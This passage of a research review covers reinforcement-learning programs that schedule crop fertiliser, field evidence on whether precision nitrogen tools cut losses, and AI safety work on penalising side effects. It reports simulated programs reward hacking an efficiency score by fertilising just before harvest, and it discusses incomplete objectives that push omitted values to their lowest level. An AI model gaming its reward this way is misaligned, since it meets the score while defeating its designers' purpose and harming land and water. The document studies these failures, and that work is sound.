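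They compared four reward functions: the NUE and surplus targets described earlier, the yield gain minus ten times the fertiliser applied (as in the original CropGym experiments), yield with the leaching penalty, and profit. They also simulated standard practice and the benchmark that is given each season's weather in advance. All figures below are medians. The last column is the median surplus minus the median loss, a rough estimate of how much the nitrogen stored in soil and straw changed over the season.

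| Programme | Yield (t/ha) | Fertiliser (kg/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | NUE | Loss (kg/ha) | Profit (€/ha) | Change in stored nitrogen (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 9.61 | 220 | 52.6 | 0.78 | 45.0 | 1,490 | +8 |
| NUE program | 9.43 | 190 | 27.2 | 0.87 | 42.6 | 1,440 | −15 |
| Yield-gain program | 9.61 | 210 | 50.2 | 0.79 | 47.9 | 1,460 | +2 |
| Leaching-penalty program | 9.05 | 140 | −11.1 | 1.07 | 34.8 | 1,390 | −46 |
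| Profit program | 9.93 | 290 | 120.4 | 0.61 | 46.3 | 1,490 | +74 |
| Perfect-foresight benchmark | 9.73 | 202 | 39.9 | 0.83 | 37.6 | 1,490 | +2 |

The profit program left a nitrogen surplus of 120 kg/ha, more than twice that of standard practice, and earned no more money. Yet its losses were only about 1 kg/ha higher. Most of the extra nitrogen was still in the soil or in the stems and leaves at harvest, and the simulation ended before it could leave the field.

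The leaching-penalty program had the lowest losses, but its surplus fell to −11 kg/ha, which is soil mining. A rough calculation with the program's weights shows why this raised its score. Compared with standard practice, it produced 560 kg less grain (−112 points), used 80 kg less fertiliser (+80 points) and lost 10.2 kg less nitrogen (+51 points), a net gain of 19 points. Without the leaching term, the same change would have lowered its score by 32 points. The formula had no penalty for taking nitrogen from the soil, so the program could replace fertiliser with soil reserves without losing points. The calculation is approximate because it combines medians, and because the reported losses include denitrification while the penalty covers only leaching. The 95% confidence interval for the median surplus runs from −27 to +12 kg/ha, so the typical season may have been close to balance.

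In Florida, the penalty came on top of a guide that wasted both water and nitrogen. Here, standard practice was already close to the best fixed dose for the site, so avoiding losses meant giving up grain. The penalty program earned about €100 per hectare less than standard practice and lost about 10 kg less nitrogen, a cost of roughly €10 for each kilogram of loss avoided.

### A smaller surplus, but not clearly a smaller loss

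The NUE program cut the surplus by 27 kg/ha compared with standard practice, a statistically very clear result. It used 30 kg/ha less fertiliser and yielded 0.15 t/ha less wheat. The median difference in actual losses was only 3.9 kg/ha. With a p-value of 0.30, a reduction at least that large would appear about three times in ten even if losses were the same under both. The published confidence interval, −3.2 to 5.4, does not contain the estimate of −3.9, so one of those figures is probably a misprint.

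Much of the loss was outside the program's control. The test field started each season with 70 kg/ha of mineral nitrogen, and Baja and colleagues note that a high starting amount mostly leaches early in the season. The earlier comparison of starting levels suggests that roughly 32 of the 45 kg/ha lost under standard practice depended on nitrogen already in the soil when the season began.

The NUE program also missed at least one target in at least half of the tests, since its median reward was 0.99 and a score above 1 requires both NUE and surplus to be in range. In 10 of the 39 years its NUE was above 0.9, which risks soil mining. Standard practice stayed within the NUE range every year, although its surplus was usually too high. The reward function pushed the surplus down, but in some seasons this replaced an excessive surplus with a risk of soil mining.

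The perfect-foresight benchmark had a median surplus of 39.9 kg/ha on every soil tested, just inside the limit of 40. More nitrogen raised the yield, and the score did not reward staying further below the limit. An optimiser that can hit a target range exactly will tend to use the whole allowance.

### Fertilising just before harvest

In early experiments, Baja and colleagues found that programs learned to manipulate the NUE score. They held back fertiliser for most of the season, which kept inputs low and raised NUE, then applied some just before harvest. The researchers call this reward hacking (earning a high score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose) and describe it as unrealistic and potentially harmful.

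They do not explain why the late dose paid, but their formula suggests a reason. Suppose a field receives 120 kg/ha of fertiliser and another 23.5 kg/ha from seed and the air, and the grain contains 160 kg/ha of nitrogen. The field is being mined, and both parts of the score suffer. Now suppose the program adds 40 kg/ha a week before harvest, too late for the crop to use:

| | Without the late dose | With the late dose |
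|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen supplied (kg/ha) | 143.5 | 183.5 |
| Nitrogen in grain (kg/ha) | 160 | 160 |
| NUE | 1.11 | 0.87 |
| Surplus (kg/ha) | −16.5 | 23.5 |
| NUE score × surplus score | 0.66 | 1 |
| Credit for yield | No | Yes |

The late dose brings both figures into range and so earns the credit for yield, although it doesn't change the harvest. On a real field, much of that 40 kg could leach over the following autumn and winter, after the simulation ends.

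The researchers stopped this with the rules mentioned earlier on the number and timing of applications. They enforced the rules with a penalty that adjusts itself during training. The algorithm estimates how often the current policy breaks a rule and updates a multiplier, λ:

new λ = old λ + learning rate × expected violations

Training then minimises the program's usual error plus λ × expected violations. With a fixed penalty, a program might still do better by breaking the rules, but here λ keeps rising for as long as the violations continue. In the 2020 season, for which Baja and colleagues show the full schedules, both the NUE program and the yield-gain program obeyed the rules. The environment in *To Measure or Not* instead uses a fixed penalty, deducting the equivalent of 10 kg of wheat for each trip to apply fertiliser.

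### Why limits on NUE and surplus failed

Baja and colleagues used the same method to impose environmental limits on the programs with the other three rewards. The limits were the target ranges from the NUE program's reward. All three programs had a median surplus outside the permitted range of 0 to 40 kg/ha: 120 for profit, 50 for yield gain and −11 for the leaching penalty.

The two kinds of limit differ in what the program needs to predict. A program that fertilises after flowering breaks the rule at that moment, so training can easily link the violation to the action. Surplus is known only at harvest and depends on every earlier dose and on months of weather. The method uses a separate neural network to predict future violations, but the network predicted NUE and surplus poorly even with full data on nitrogen inputs and outputs. Without good predictions, the program could not learn from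 the rising penalty which doses to change.

Another, simpler cause may be an error in the two formulas. As printed, they apply a penalty when NUE and surplus are inside the permitted range instead of outside it. This is probably a slip in the notation, but if the code contained the same error, training would have penalised the programs for meeting the limits.

Baja and colleagues conclude that putting NUE and surplus directly into the reward gives a stronger learning signal, and they suggest trying algorithms that enforce limits more strictly. Their results show that one method worked with limits on individual actions but failed with limits on a season's outcome, which does not rule out environmental constraints in general.

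### Sandy soil and extreme rain

The researchers trained the programs on one silty loam and then tested them on other soils. The NUE program applied a median of 190 kg/ha in all five soil conditions, even though its readings included soil moisture and nitrate. This was reasonable when only the starting nitrogen changed, because the perfect-foresight benchmark also kept its dose almost constant. On sand it worked badly:

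| Programme on sand | Fertiliser (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Surplus (kg/ha) | Loss (kg/ha) | Profit (€/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard practice | 220 | 8.54 | 78.3 | 101.3 | 1,300 |
| NUE program | 190 | 7.73 | 54.9 | 95.7 | 1,190 |
| Yield-gain program | 210 | 7.91 | 70.0 | 109.8 | 1,210 |
| Perfect-foresight benchmark | 181 | 8.57 | 39.9 | 59.3 | 1,310 |

The NUE program lost about 6 kg/ha less nitrogen than standard practice, but the farmer lost 0.8 tonnes of wheat and €110 per hectare. The benchmark cut nitrogen losses by 42 kg/ha without reducing yield or profit. It was given the weather in advance, so no real program could match it, but the gap suggests that better timing matters a great deal on sandy soil. The yield-gain program's results also suggest this, since it used less fertiliser than standard practice but lost more nitrogen.

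On clay, the NUE program again applied 30 kg/ha less than standard practice, but losses fell only from 0.8 to 0.4 kg/ha. Its reward function set the same surplus target for every soil, whether leaching was severe or almost absent. Baja and colleagues suggest training on a wide range of soils and giving the program a memory of earlier weeks, so it can learn how each soil behaves.

Neither change would fully solve the problem of extreme rain, which spoiled the NUE program's 2020 season. Standard practice did just as poorly that year. The researchers propose adding weather forecasts to the program's readings, but warn that extreme events remain hard to predict.

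### Does penalising one loss increase another?

Nitrogen kept out of groundwater can still escape as nitrous oxide. The Dutch study cannot show whether this happened, because it reports leaching and denitrification as a single figure. Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by simulating maize in Michigan with 2012 weather. They trained one program with a leaching penalty, one with a nitrous oxide penalty and one with both.

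| Penalty | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Irrigation (mm) | Nitrate leached (kg/ha) | Nitrous oxide (kg/ha) | Score on its own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaching only | 11,190 | 140 | 310 | 0.0009 | 0.314 | 1,338 |
| Nitrous oxide only | 10,549 | 140 | 270 | 0.21 | 0.223 | 1,267 |
| Both | 11,305 | 180 | 300 | 0.175 | 0.251 | 1,272 |

The program penalised only for leaching caused 41% more nitrous oxide emissions than the one penalised only for nitrous oxide, but the second program caused more nitrate leaching. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher emissions to wetter soil, because the first program irrigated more.

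This is weak evidence of a trade-off. The study tested each program in one simulated season, and the differences are tiny in absolute terms. For nitrate, the difference is 0.2 kg/ha, compared with the 36 kg/ha that leached in Florida even under the profit policy. Every program was trained with at least one of the two penalties, so the results cannot show whether the leaching penalty raised emissions or the nitrous oxide penalty lowered them.

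As in Florida, a policy trained on a different reward beat the one trained on the reward used for scoring. Under the formula with both penalties, the leaching-only policy scores 1,338 − 100 × 0.314, or about 1,307 points, while the policy trained on that formula scored 1,272. The 35-point gap is larger than the nitrous oxide penalty in any of the three runs, so chance differences in training could explain the whole pattern.

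The same group found a similar conflict when they simulated temperature increases of up to 3°C, this time with 300 simulated seasons for each case. Programs retrained for the warmer climate caused much less nitrate leaching than the original program, but about 0.1 kg/ha more nitrous oxide emissions, even though the reward penalised both. The penalty was 100 points per kilogram, so the extra emissions reduced the reward by only 10 points, and savings elsewhere outweighed this. In an earlier version of the study, Wang and colleagues report that the program reduced leaching and input use but increased nitrous oxide emissions. Penalising every loss therefore does not guarantee that every loss falls, because the program will accept more of whichever loss reduces its reward least.

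These simulations are also limited because the emission model does not take soil nitrate as an input. In a real field, nitrate that does not leach remains available to the bacteria that produce nitrous oxide, so the study could miss the most direct way in which reducing leaching can increase emissions.

### Beyond one season

All of these experiments treat each season separately. At Lelystad, the simulated field began every year with the same amount of mineral nitrogen, regardless of how much the program had left in the soil the year before. Depleting the soil therefore had no effect on the next year's wheat, nor did a large surplus leach the following winter.

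The Dutch figures give a rough idea of how much this matters. Under standard practice, when the field started the season with more nitrogen, it lost about 70% of the extra before harvest. The NUE program left about 23 kg/ha less in the field than standard practice did. If all of that difference had been nitrate, the next season's losses could have been about 16 kg/ha lower, four times the reduction the study measured. The true effect would be smaller, because some of the nitrogen was in straw and organic matter, which release it slowly. Even so, one-season tests probably understate the benefit of a smaller surplus.

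One-season simulations also understate the effects of soil mining. The leaching-penalty program left about 54 kg/ha less nitrogen in the field than standard practice. Over several years, the soil would supply less nitrogen to each crop, and the program would have to apply more fertiliser or harvests would shrink. A one-season simulation cannot show how quickly that would happen or whether the lower losses would last.

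Running the leaching penalty for ten or twenty consecutive seasons would be a useful next experiment, and suitable simulators exist. *WOFOSTGym* can simulate several years, crops and farms. *Current applications and potential future directions of reinforcement learning-based Digital Twins* (2024) describes CyclesGym, in which programs learn crop rotations from the nitrogen level of the soil.

Another approach is to include soil damage in the reward function. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (2026) subtracts from profit a financial penalty for nitrogen leaching, nitrogen oversupply, waterlogging, deep drainage and the loss of soil organic carbon. A penalty for carbon loss gives a program some incentive to conserve the soil, although carbon is only an indirect measure of the nitrogen that crops remove.

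### Field tests

Both main studies present field trials as the next step. Tao and colleagues planned experiments with crop scientists at the University of Illinois. Baja and colleagues chose to work first on a digital twin, which combines a simulator with data from a real field. *Interoperable agricultural digital twins with reinforcement learning intelligence*, by Kallenberg, Baja and colleagues, continues that work. No field trial of a reinforcement-learning program with a penalty for nitrogen losses appears to have followed. Xu and He compared their cotton program's schedule with one from a real field experiment, but they only simulated the crop grown under the program's schedule.

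The closest later test used a different kind of optimiser. *Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports trials on winter wheat in England, run by a separate group from the one that studied nitrous oxide in Michigan. The system predicts how yield will respond to nitrogen and recommends the most profitable dose, with no penalty for losses. Between 2024 and 2026 it recommended 21% less nitrogen than standard practice on average, and yield did not fall significantly in any of the seven comparisons. An earlier version, tested in 2023–24, recommended 18% more nitrogen than standard practice without raising the yield.

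The English trials did not report leaching. The researchers measured nitrous oxide at three sites in one season and found no significant difference between plots that followed the recommendation and plots under standard practice. At one site, the recommendation plots emitted 0.62 kg/ha of nitrogen as nitrous oxide, compared with 0.39 under standard practice, but the standard deviation between plots was about 0.28 kg/ha. This standard deviation is three times the largest difference in emissions between penalties in the Michigan simulation, so a trial of this size would be unlikely to detect an effect that small.

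## Do precision nitrogen tools reduce losses in real fields?

Farmers could buy sensors and software for adjusting nitrogen doses long before researchers trained programs in crop simulators, so these older tools have far more field evidence. In many trials they saved fertiliser without reducing the harvest. Few researchers also measured the nitrogen that escaped, and most who did found reductions smaller than the cut in fertiliser or too uncertain to separate from chance.

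### How the tools choose a dose

Variable-rate application means changing the dose from place to place within a field. The spreader tracks its position by satellite and adjusts its flow according to a map or a sensor on the tractor. Hagn, Mittermayer and colleagues (2025) describe the weaknesses of both in *Effects of Sensor-Based, Site-Specific Nitrogen Fertilizer Application on Crop Yield*. A map divides the field into zones by soil or past growth but does not account for the current season's weather. A canopy sensor measures the light that the leaves reflect, which software uses to estimate how much nitrogen the plants contain. The reading does not show how much the soil can yield, so the software may recommend a large dose for a poor patch that will never use it.

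Hagn and colleagues therefore combined a map with a sensor. Their system draws zones from five years of satellite images, gives each zone a target yield and calculates:

dose = (nitrogen the crop should contain by the next application − nitrogen it contains now) × correction factor

The factor allows for nitrogen that the soil releases or ties up, and for the share of the fertiliser that the crop can use. If the wheat contains 80 kg/ha of nitrogen now and should contain 120 kg/ha by the next application, a factor of 1.2 gives a dose of 48 kg/ha.

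Model-based tools such as Adapt-N can work without a canopy sensor. They estimate how much nitrogen rain has already removed and adjust later applications to match.

To test a tool, a farmer usually fertilises some strips of a field with the tool's doses and neighbouring strips with a uniform dose, then weighs the harvest from each. The Science Societies, a group of American agronomy, crop and soil associations, count 125 on-farm strip trials of one tool, Adapt-N. Neighbouring strips have the same weather and similar soil, so the yield comparison is fair. Nitrate losses are harder to compare because water from several strips can run into the same drain. Like vendors' savings figures, the results also depend on the baseline, because the best uniform dose for a field is far harder to beat than an excessive one.

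### Trials that measured losses

The most informative trial took place at Waseca in southern Minnesota, on maize grown above buried drainage pipes (tiles). Mulla, Kaiser and colleagues divided a 16-hectare field into nine subfields, as described in *Comparison of real-time N stress sensors and remote sensing*. Four received the full economic optimum rate of nitrogen before planting. Another four received a third of that rate before planting and a second dose, calculated from canopy readings, once the maize was growing.

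The sensor-guided subfields used 33% less nitrogen in 2016, 24% less in 2017 and 52% less in 2019, with no effect on yield. *Effects of fertilizer timing and variable rate N on nitrate–N losses* (2019) reports that nitrate concentrations in weekly samples of drainage water were 13% lower in 2016 and 18% lower in 2017 than under the single spring dose.

Both publications also report a much larger cut, of about 40%, in the nitrate that drains away each year, but this figure comes from a simulation. The same model predicted that concentrations would fall by 23% in 2016, ten percentage points more than the samples showed. The sensor also cannot account for all of the measured improvement, because the treatment changed the timing as well as the dose. In the simulation, splitting the application cut the annual nitrate load by 28% even without sensor-guided rates.

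The fertiliser savings may also shrink over time. Mulla and colleagues attribute them to the maize's use of nitrogen from the soil. The sensor-guided subfields had an average nitrogen use efficiency (NUE) of 96%, above the upper limit of 90% that Oenema and colleagues suggest.

Bohman, Rosen and Mulla (2020), in *Impact Of Variable Rate Nitrogen And Reduced Irrigation Management On Nitrate Leaching*, found no clear benefit for irrigated potatoes on loamy sand. Their sensor-guided treatment used 22 kg/ha less nitrogen than recommended practice in 2016 and 44 kg/ha less in 2017, but leaching did not differ significantly. Their other treatments suggest that cuts of this size have little effect. Raising the dose from 45 to 270 kg/ha increased the average nitrate concentration in drainage water only from 7.1 to 10.4 mg per litre. If the relationship is roughly linear, a cut of 44 kg/ha would lower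 the concentration by about 0.6 mg per litre, whereas the average across all treatments differed by 7.2 mg per litre between the two years. *Reducing nitrate leaching from potato production* (CSA News, 2020) adds that watering 15% less cut the nitrate load by 17% without affecting yield.

*Effects of variable rate fertiliser application on selected macronutrients leaching* (Vopravil, Formánek and colleagues, 2025) compared standard and variable-rate fertilising on five cereal fields in the Czech Republic. After harvest, the researchers applied 100 mm of artificial rain in 100 minutes, or twice as much on one very dry field, and collected the water 25 cm below the surface. Where the table gives two figures, the field had two variable-rate zones.

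| Field and harvest year | Nitrogen applied: standard → variable (kg/ha) | Nitrate nitrogen leached: standard → variable (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| Bořanovice, 2022 | 21 → 21 | 21.7 → 16.7 |
| Veliká Ves, 2022 | 15 → 15 | 19.8 → 8.8 |
| Předboj, 2023 | 130 → 110 or 95 | 2.3 → 1.1 in both |
| Kojetice, 2023 | 54 → 56 or 67 | 1.1 → 1.1 or 2.0 |
| Bášť, 2024 | 0 → 14 or 16 | 8.2 → 3.6 or 7.5 |

Vopravil and colleagues found no significant difference in nitrate leaching or yield in any of the four fields where they ran statistical tests. Leaching was lower in most of the variable-rate zones, but Předboj was the only field where they tested a lower dose of nitrogen, and its yield fell from 7.82 to 6.93 t/ha. The other fields received the same amount of nitrogen or more, often in a different fertiliser product. Each treatment had only four collectors per field. At Bášť, the unfertilised comparison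 leached more than either fertilised zone, which suggests that soil differences outweighed any effect of the treatment.

Evidence on nitrous oxide is also preliminary. Manitoba Co-operator's *Precision 4R cuts farm greenhouse gas emissions* (2025) describes the first results from canola fields at three sites on the Canadian Prairies. Researchers divided each field into ten zones and compared a flat rate of urea, a common nitrogen fertiliser, with variable rates. With variable-rate urea, emissions fell sharply in the wet hollows at Indian Head in 2024. Near Saskatoon, they fell on the middle slopes. The article gives no emission figures or totals for whole fields, and the project still had two years to run.

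### Trials that infer losses from the dose

Most field research on precision tools measures only fertiliser and yield. *Reviewing the evidence on precision agriculture and environmental sustainability* screened 444 publications and found 54 with evidence from field trials or models. The review reports environmental benefits in 45 of them, but it counts using less fertiliser as a benefit, so many of the 45 may not show that pollution fell.

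*Site-Specific Drivers of Sensor-Based Nitrogen Management* (Paccioretti, Puntel and colleagues, 2025) compared sensor-based nitrogen doses with farmers' usual practice in 17 site-years (a site-year is one site in one season). In maize, the sensor-based doses used an average of 40 kg/ha less nitrogen without reducing yield. In wheat, the differences were not significant.

The Bavarian wheat trials of Hagn and colleagues are a harder test of precision tools because their uniform dose followed the formula in the German Fertiliser Ordinance, which already accounts for mineral nitrogen in the soil.

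| Field and season | Change in nitrogen applied (kg/ha) | Change in yield | Change in surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, 2020/21 | −12 | 0.3 t/ha lower in one of three zones | 17–21 kg/ha lower in two zones |
| B1, 2021/22 | +34 | Not significant | About 28 kg/ha higher |
| C1, 2021/22 | −38 | 0.3 t/ha lower in one of three zones | 25–30 kg/ha lower |
| C2, 2022/23 | +20 | Not significant | 23 kg/ha higher |

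The study's summary highlights the saving of 38 kg/ha, but across the four fields the tool used about 1 kg/ha more than the uniform method. In field C2, a cold, wet spring had turned the leaves yellow. The software calculated a severe nitrogen shortage from the sensor readings and recommended very high doses, which the researchers reduced. Even the reduced doses left a larger surplus with no gain in yield.

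The British consultancy ADAS tested how much farmers could gain by varying the nitrogen dose within a field. The trials, described in AA Farmer's *Research shows limited benefit from variable rate nitrogen*, covered wheat, barley and oilseed rape on 11 commercial farms over five years. The researchers divided fields into hundreds of small squares, gave them different doses and used the harvest to calculate the best dose for each square. Within one field, the best doses differed by more than 200 kg/ha. Yet giving every square its best dose would have added only about 0.05 t/ha of yield and £10/ha of profit compared with the best uniform dose. The gain is so small because the yield curve has a flat top, which Arya and colleagues exploit.

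ADAS also found almost no difference in greenhouse-gas emissions, but it modelled these. In the model, extra emissions from squares that received too much nitrogen cancelled out the savings from squares that received too little. A model that multiplies every kilogram of fertiliser by the same emission factor would always produce this result. If real losses rise faster once the crop has had enough nitrogen, the extra losses from the overfertilised squares would outweigh the savings from the underfertilised ones.

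Choosing the right average dose seems to matter more than mapping each patch. AHDB's *Automating nitrogen fertiliser management for cereals (Auto-N)* (2016) found that recommended doses in Britain often differed from measured optimum doses by more than 50 kg/ha. Farmers can look for a better average without buying a sensor. In 2025, Practical Farmers of Iowa (2026) organised 27 trials in four Midwestern states that compared farmers' usual dose for maize with lower ones. In 19 trials, a lower dose potentially saved money. Most participants had used soil-health practices for at least five years, so other farmers might not do as well.

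Vendors' results are weaker still. Topraq, a company that combines plant-sap sensors with AI, claims that a single block of a Turkish mandarin orchard used 72% less nitrogen and carried more fruit (Printz, 2026, *AI Could Help Farmers Cut Inputs, But Affordability is Key*). The company gave no figures for leaching or emissions.

### Why losses do not follow the dose

Field measurements in Illinois suggest that about half the nitrate lost under maize comes from the soil's organic matter. University of Illinois researchers are monitoring drainage tiles under 23 fields in the north-west of the state, measuring the flow every five minutes and sampling the water for nitrate. *Monitoring system evaluates nutrient losses through field tiles* (AgriNews, 2026) reports that average losses over two seasons were 14 pounds per acre (roughly 16 kg/ha) under maize and about 7 pounds per acre (8 kg/ha) under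 soybeans. Andrew Margenot, a crop scientist on the project, bases his conclusion about organic matter on this comparison, because farmers do not apply nitrogen to soybeans.

On that estimate, if a 20% cut in fertiliser reduced the fertiliser's share of the loss by 20%, the total loss would fall by only 10%. The estimate is rough, because nitrate under soybeans can include fertiliser left over from the previous year's maize. The half attributed to the soil could also fall after many years of lower doses, since part of it began as fertiliser.

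The effect of a cut also depends on the starting dose. Christianson and Harmel, in *4R Water Quality Impacts*, analysed nearly 1,000 site-years of drainage measurements from North America. For land growing maize every year, they fitted these curves, where N is the dose and both quantities are in kg/ha:

- wet years: loss = 27.1 + 0.84 × e^(0.019N)
- dry years: loss = 10.0 + 0.94 × e^(0.015N)

Applying the formulas to a 20% cut gives very different results:

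| Cut in dose (kg/ha) | Loss in a wet year (kg/ha) | Loss in a dry year (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 → 160 | 65 → 45 (−31%) | 29 → 20 (−30%) |
| 150 → 120 | 42 → 35 (−15%) | 19 → 16 (−17%) |
| 100 → 80 | 33 → 31 (−5%) | 14 → 13 (−8%) |

A tool can therefore cut losses by a larger proportion than it cuts the dose on a farm that applies far too much fertiliser, but it hardly reduces them on a careful farm. The wet-year formula gives a loss of 28 kg/ha even without fertiliser. The curves fit loosely, with dose explaining only 25% of the variation in losses in wet years and 8% in dry ones. Christianson and Harmel found no significant relationship between dose and loss for maize grown in rotation with soybeans.

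Rain after application can outweigh the benefit of a well-chosen dose. Mulla and colleagues cite a 15-year Minnesota study in which 73% of annual nitrate loss occurred from April to June, because the soil is wet and crops still use little water. Fertiliser spread before planting is exposed to that rain, and using a sensor to reduce a later dose cannot prevent the earlier loss. Splitting the application should help, but Christianson and Harmel found no significant difference in losses between application times. They compared different fields in different years, so weather and soil could have hidden an effect. At Waseca, the separate estimate for timing comes only from the simulation, so the effect of timing in real fields remains uncertain.

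Tile drains make the link between rain and losses even less regular. One Illinois field received 14% less rain and snow in 2025 than in 2024, but its tiles carried 45% less water. Three sites within ten miles of each other had very different peak flows, despite similar rain and the same crop rotation. A practice that changes how much water drains can therefore achieve more than a modest change in dose. In the Illinois research, fields with a rye cover crop lost about 10 pounds of nitrate per acre, compared with 15 without one, and their tiles carried almost half as much water.

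CIMMYT, the international maize and wheat research centre, reports that the balance between nitrogen applied and nitrogen harvested predicted nitrous oxide emissions as well as or better than the dose alone. If a farmer applies 20 kg/ha less nitrogen and the harvest contains 20 kg/ha less, the balance is unchanged.

### Rebound effects and uneven adoption

Fertiliser savings can lead indirectly to more pollution through a rebound effect, in which a more efficient tool makes an activity cheaper and people do more of it. Farmers might use the savings to grow crops that need more nitrogen, or to farm land that was not worth cultivating before. If a tool cuts losses per hectare by 10%, an 11% increase in cropped area cancels the benefit.

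Based on the Illinois averages, a tool that cuts the nitrogen loss under maize by 10% would save 1.4 pounds per acre. If cheaper fertilising also persuades a farmer to plant one acre of maize instead of soybeans, the extra 7 pounds lost there would cancel the savings on five acres. This estimate may exaggerate the risk, because Christianson and Harmel report that drainage losses did not differ significantly between continuous maize and a maize–soybean rotation.

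A strip trial cannot detect either kind of rebound, because the researchers fix the crop and the area in advance. Detecting rebound would take records of fertiliser purchases and land use from whole farms, before and after they adopt a tool. The trials do show how large the incentive might be. A gain of £10/ha, as in the ADAS research, is unlikely to bring much new land into cultivation. *Economic evaluation of variable rate nitrogen management of canola* reports average gains of up to $65/ha over ten fields, but results at individual sites ranged from a loss of $91 to a gain of $352.

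The canola trials also show that a tool can redistribute fertiliser without saving much of it. Varying the dose by zone used only about 8% less nitrogen than applying a uniform rate, probably because larger doses in the productive zones offset smaller ones elsewhere.

Adoption has been slow. Mulla and colleagues cite a 2015 estimate that more than two-thirds of fields in the upper Midwest received a uniform dose. Hagn and colleagues say that most farmers still apply nitrogen uniformly, although commercial sensor systems have been on sale for more than a decade. They mention the cost for small farms and doubts about the benefits. Mario Tenuta, who leads the Prairie research, expects large farms to gain the most. He also expects many farmers with 1990s equipment to retire without replacing it.

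High fertiliser prices can make precision tools a better investment. University of Vermont's *Precision payoff* reports strong interest among farmers after urea rose from $530 to nearly $900 a ton, and estimates that savings could pay for a precision spreader within a few years. Other buyers care less about saving nitrogen. In CPM (2026), a representative of the fertiliser company Yara says many customers mainly want an even crop, which is easier to harvest and less likely to fall over.

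Who adopts a tool matters because losses are concentrated. In Illinois, a few fields with heavy tile flow lose so much nitrate that the average loss is well above the median. If the farmers of those fields do not buy the tools, most of the loss could continue even with wide adoption elsewhere.

### What carries over to learned optimisers

Soil and weather limit how much any dosing system can reduce nitrogen losses. A learned optimiser cannot stop organic matter from releasing nitrate, so a better fertiliser dose can remove only part of the loss within a few seasons. The optimiser might reduce losses further if it could also reduce irrigation or recommend cover crops.

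The ADAS result puts an upper limit on the gain from better maps. The researchers calculated the best dose for each square after the harvest, using information no optimiser has in advance, and the gain was still only about £10/ha. A learned system has more room to improve a field's average dose, where errors above 50 kg/ha are common, and the timing of applications, which ADAS did not test.

Reliability carries over less well, because a learned system can fail in different ways from a fixed formula. The Bavarian researchers noticed the yellow leaves and lowered the doses. A program trained in a simulator that does not include discoloured leaves might apply the full amount. Retraining can also change a system's behaviour. One version of the English wheat system described earlier recommended more nitrogen than standard practice and the next recommended less, so a trial of one version is weak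 evidence about another.

The older tools mostly aim for a target yield or the most profitable dose, so their trials cannot show whether an optimiser trained with a leaching penalty would reduce losses further in a real field. They also cannot show whether any further reduction would come from depleting the soil, as it did in the Dutch simulation.

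## How does AI safety research penalise side effects?

Designers of AI systems rarely list everything that people want left intact, and nitrate leaching is one case of this general problem in AI safety. Researchers have proposed several general penalties for side effects and tested them mostly in tiny artificial worlds. In 2026, other researchers tested penalties on language models.

### Objectives that leave something out

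*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase is in the way, the robot will probably knock it over. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every possible disruption. A program whose objective covers only one part of the world may do great damage elsewhere for a tiny gain. For example, the Florida program with free nitrogen caused over 6,000 kg/ha of nitrate to leach for 13 kg of extra maize.

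Amodei and colleagues suggest penalising change to the environment in general. They reason that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an accidental change is more likely to hurt than help. The argument is weaker on farmland, where a field may already be polluting a well before an optimiser is used. They also treat side effects as a proxy for negative externalities, since a side effect that everyone likes needs no penalty.

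*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world, such as income, clean water and fertile soil, but gives a program an objective that includes only some of them. The paper proves that if the program settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, lowering an omitted attribute further would free resources for one in the objective, so the program could still raise its score and would not have settled.

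They also prove that optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the person's welfare below any level one cares to name. This result needs four assumptions:

- The person always prefers more of every attribute.
- All attributes compete for the same resources, so giving up some of one always makes room for more of another.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility is compact.)
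- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do serious harm.

The second assumption fails for a single maize field. In the earlier example, profit stops rising at 183 kg/ha of nitrogen, so a profit-driven program has no reason to apply more, even though more would increase water pollution. In the Florida simulation, profit and water quality improved together. The theorem applies better to a program that runs a whole farm and can keep finding new ways to earn more by polluting more water, for example by ploughing up grassland.

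Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. If the program can hold all the omitted attributes constant, any gain in its score is a real gain for the person. Alternatively, the person can keep replacing the objective with one built from whatever matters most at the time. This works only if the program wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. The second condition fails when nitrate takes decades to reach a well.

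### A price or a limit

The simplest method is to penalise a specified harm, as the leaching penalties described earlier do. The maize farmer's profit after paying for nitrogen is 5,000 + 55N − 0.15N², in kilograms of maize per hectare, where N is the nitrogen dose in kg/ha. Suppose the field leaches 10 kg/ha of nitrogen without fertiliser, plus a quarter of every kilogram applied. A program that maximises profit applies 183 kg/ha, and the field leaches 56 kg/ha. A penalty of 76 kg of maize per kilogram of nitrogen leached lowers the best dose to 120 kg/ha and leaching to 40 kg/ha.

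A constraint sets the amount instead. Suppose the limit is 40 kg/ha, and training finds the penalty λ with an adaptive multiplier like the one in the Dutch wheat study:

new λ = old λ + 2 × (leaching − 40)

As λ rises from 0 to 32, then 50, and approaches 76, the dose falls from 183 to 157, then 142, and approaches 120.

The two methods therefore agree as long as conditions match the designer's expectations. Now suppose warm, wet soil releases another 20 kg/ha of nitrate, which leaches without helping the crop:

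| | Dose (kg/ha) | Leaching (kg/ha) | Profit (kg of maize/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either method, expected conditions | 120 | 40 | 9,440 |
| Price of 76, extra nitrate from the soil | 120 | 60 | 9,440 |
| Limit of 40, extra nitrate from the soil | 40 | 40 | 6,960 |

The price does not change the fertiliser dose, because applying a kilogram less still prevents only a quarter of a kilogram of leaching. The limit protects the water, but the farmer loses about 2.5 tonnes of maize per hectare because nitrate from the soil counts towards the limit.

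### Keeping options open

Other methods try to avoid naming the harm at all. They penalise actions that reduce what is possible afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × deviation from the reward at every step, where:

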